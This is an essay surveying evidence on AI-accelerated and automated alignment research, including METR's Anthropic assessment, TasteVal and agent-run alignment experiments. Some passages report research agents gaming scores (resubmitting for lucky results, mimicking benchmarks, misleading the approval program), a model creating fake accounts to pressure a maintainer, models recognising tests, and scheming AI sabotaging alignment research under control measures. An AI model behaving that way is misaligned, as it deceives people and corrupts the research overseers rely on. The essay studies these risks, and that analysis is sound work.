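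METR examined the same question at Anthropic in an assessment published in November 2026. It had access to the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

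METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). By that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra AI help. The estimate could be too high, because it relies on tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgment more than they should, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

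Anthropic's staff thought the effect on their own work was far larger. Those using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the polls were accurate, the company as a whole could be working only twice as fast. This would happen if AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times faster and left the rest, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged.

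The amount of code is a misleading measure of productivity for a similar reason. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated from this that coding agents had made researchers there more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of how much AI speeds up alignment research. OpenAI reports that the number of human workweeks recorded under Safety and Alignment rose by 77% between January and September, but the increase came from new hires and from researchers who moved from other work. OpenAI was putting more people on safety while its agents were rapidly improving, which suggests that it did not yet consider the agents a substitute for human researchers.

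### Choosing what to try

Even researchers who can run any experiment have to decide which one to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. It gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist manipulative prompts. Each model could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip, and experiments ran one at a time.

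Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time an expert needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed, so if the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

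Jaffe and Sherburn found no genuinely new component in 540 of the models' final submissions. The experts produced none either, so the problems may not have required one. But the strongest experts were better than the models at recognising lucky results. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas a leading model rarely repeated a run. Models also did worse without a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four problems, the models' multipliers roughly halved, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

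The experiment began with problems that people had already chosen, and choosing the problem may be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found something similar in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

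### Agents that do alignment research

Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how well it worked. It then trained a small language model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was

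share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% on a benchmark had closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

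The best methods reduced all ten failures. The gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents had no information about and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which did well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

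Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When a problem already has good tests and cheap experiments, one more person with an idea may add very little.

The agents tended to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques. This did not obviously hurt their scores, but a thousand copies of one model may produce far fewer than a thousand independent approaches. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. The results were at least as good on the benchmarks, but on separate audits one method did much better and the other worse.

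In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on automated audits, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audits covered the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so they give little information about other failures.

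Chen and colleagues caught agents gaming the score in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better result by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its methods (some attempts did more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported result. The true number may be higher, because Opus 4.8 itself confirmed the cases, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents are not good enough at locating such hacks.

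### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Mathematics shows what a very large number of agents can do when a computer can check the result. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the answer in 88 hours.

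This took 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. McAleese's 604 safety researchers would need almost nine months to work as many hours. A computer could check the finished proof, so nobody had to read all that work or trust the agents that did it. People still had to check that the proof proved the right statement, but that is a much smaller job.

The agents may have had help with the idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, produced with a lot of AI help, that the equations can break down even without an outside force. Neither result needed a large number of mathematicians.

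People have to review the papers submitted to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The public list for the 2027 conference showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in recent years. With three reviews per paper and one day per review, that would take about 5,000 days of work, compared with 2,400 for 800 papers. The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work.

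A proof checker would not remove all of this burden, because it cannot determine whether a correct result matters. Resolution's plan to automate alignment theory has the same limit.

### Research that people can only argue about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects the automation of alignment research to depend on how well people can evaluate each kind. Some of this research improves a number, such as a model's rate of sycophancy. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science. For example, an interpretability researcher who claims to have found a model's mechanism for lying can predict what disabling it will do, and others can test the prediction. Carlsmith calls this empirical alignment research and thinks people can evaluate it fairly well.

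Conceptual research is different because people cannot test it when they need to judge it. Carlsmith's examples include overall safety strategies, accounts of which threats are realistic, and theories of agency that do not yet make testable predictions. People can judge such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and their record in philosophy and politics suggests they often fail to agree. Carlsmith expects that making superintelligence safe will require some conceptual research.

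A natural first goal is an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Jan Leike called this a minimum viable product for alignment. Carlsmith argues that building it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build this system. The system could then do the remaining work much faster, and might succeed where people working alone would fail.

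AI systems could do the empirical work first, which could then help with the conceptual work. People can judge research by examining it directly or by checking whether its source is trustworthy, and large numbers of automated empirical researchers could improve both methods. For example, these researchers could have AI systems debate questions with known answers and measure how often human judges reach the right answer. They could also study whether a system that is honest on tasks people can check stays honest on other tasks, and develop interpretability tools that look for signs of deception. People would then have better grounds for accepting or rejecting conceptual work by similar systems.

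The most uncertain step is applying methods tested on questions with known answers to questions without them. A debate method that works on physics problems might fail on a safety strategy, where a persuasive mistake can go unnoticed for years. Carlsmith accepts that nobody knows how far such methods will generalize. One reason for hope is that AI companies need to solve much the same problem to automate capabilities research and other sciences, but a general solution might come too late for alignment.

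In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone are still likely to produce convincing alignment research with systematic errors that nobody notices. They expect these errors to be harder to find than human ones. Even when each experiment is easy to check, it is hard to judge what a large body of experiments implies about the safety of the next model.

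Copies of the same model make this worse. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten share one blind spot, the chance is still 20%, even though ten reassuring studies look like much stronger evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on difficult research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the agents' judgments can be compared with a known answer.

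### When the researcher may be misaligned

A worse risk than honest mistakes is that an AI system with its own goals could sabotage alignment research, or do it badly on purpose, so that its successors would share those goals. The people relying on the system would need to solve the alignment problem before they could trust it to help them solve it.

Carlsmith replies that the first systems able to do this research may not be scheming, meaning secretly working to gain power. He thinks current models probably are not, and systems built similarly might not be either. Developers could also use systems that work on short, limited tasks and have no long-term goals of their own. The incidents of 2026 make this reply somewhat less comforting. Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, so a model can deceive people to finish a task even if it has no plan to take power.

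People could also look for scheming and train it away, with AI doing much of the work. This is plausible if weaker models that people have good reason to trust can help test stronger ones. It is less reassuring if a model can recognise the tests, as several already can.

If AI systems might still be scheming, Carlsmith would consider using them only for research that people could check very thoroughly, while preventing them from escaping or manipulating anyone. The aim would be to get enough good research from them to rule out scheming in later systems. Carlsmith calls this very dangerous and would first look for another plan, such as slowing down. The approach would also work much better for experiments and proofs than for conceptual research, where subtle sabotage might look like a reasonable opinion.

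### Whether AI can save time as well as labour

More agents cannot shorten steps that must be done in order, but faster agents can. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer series of experiments lets a researcher learn from each result before choosing the next, while a larger cluster of chips only allows more experiments per round. Their multiplier measures serial computing time, so Opus 5.5's score of 2.3 means reaching the expert's result with less than half as much serial computing time. If the same gain applied to Soares's 25-year piece of work, it would take about 11 years. But Soares was thinking of people who spend years finding new concepts, and the experiment did not measure that.

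Waiting for results also limits the gain. Suppose a project takes a year, with six months of thinking and programming and six months of experiments that have to run in order. An agent that thinks and programs ten times faster would finish in 6.6 months. If it also cut the experimental time by a factor of 2.3, it would finish in about 3.2 months. Adding a thousand more agents would not make those experiments run faster. Chen and colleagues note that some alignment failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, so testing a remedy could be slow.

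Alignment research also has to speed up about as much as capabilities research. If AI doubles the speed of both, Soares's 26-year deadline shrinks to 13 years and the 25 years of alignment work to 12.5, which just meets the deadline. If capabilities research doubles in speed but alignment research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, the work takes almost 17 years and misses the 13-year deadline. This uneven speedup is a serious possibility because capabilities research usually has better metrics to optimize. Carlsmith wants developers to slow down even if they succeed in automating alignment research, because rushing it would still be dangerous.

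### The people who become scarcer

Agents are making it less important to have many people who can program and run standard experiments, which is much of what a short fellowship teaches. They are also increasing the need for people who can build good tests. Chen and colleagues' agents needed benchmarks as targets, and improvements from training against only one benchmark did not carry over to others. People had to choose several that measured the same failure in different ways, and they will also have to notice failures that have no benchmark yet.

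Checking the work takes far more human time than producing it. Running five of their agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips used for training. Paying a researcher $150 an hour to spend an hour reading each of 150 methods would cost $22,500. Automatic scores make most of that reading unnecessary, but conceptual research has no automatic score. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field with few experts who can give AI systems feedback and few examples of excellent work to train them on.

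There are already too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers, and reviewing AI agents' work will take more of their time. Newcomers could eventually share the reviewing, but many researchers learn to recognise a bad experiment by running experiments themselves, and agents are taking over that work.
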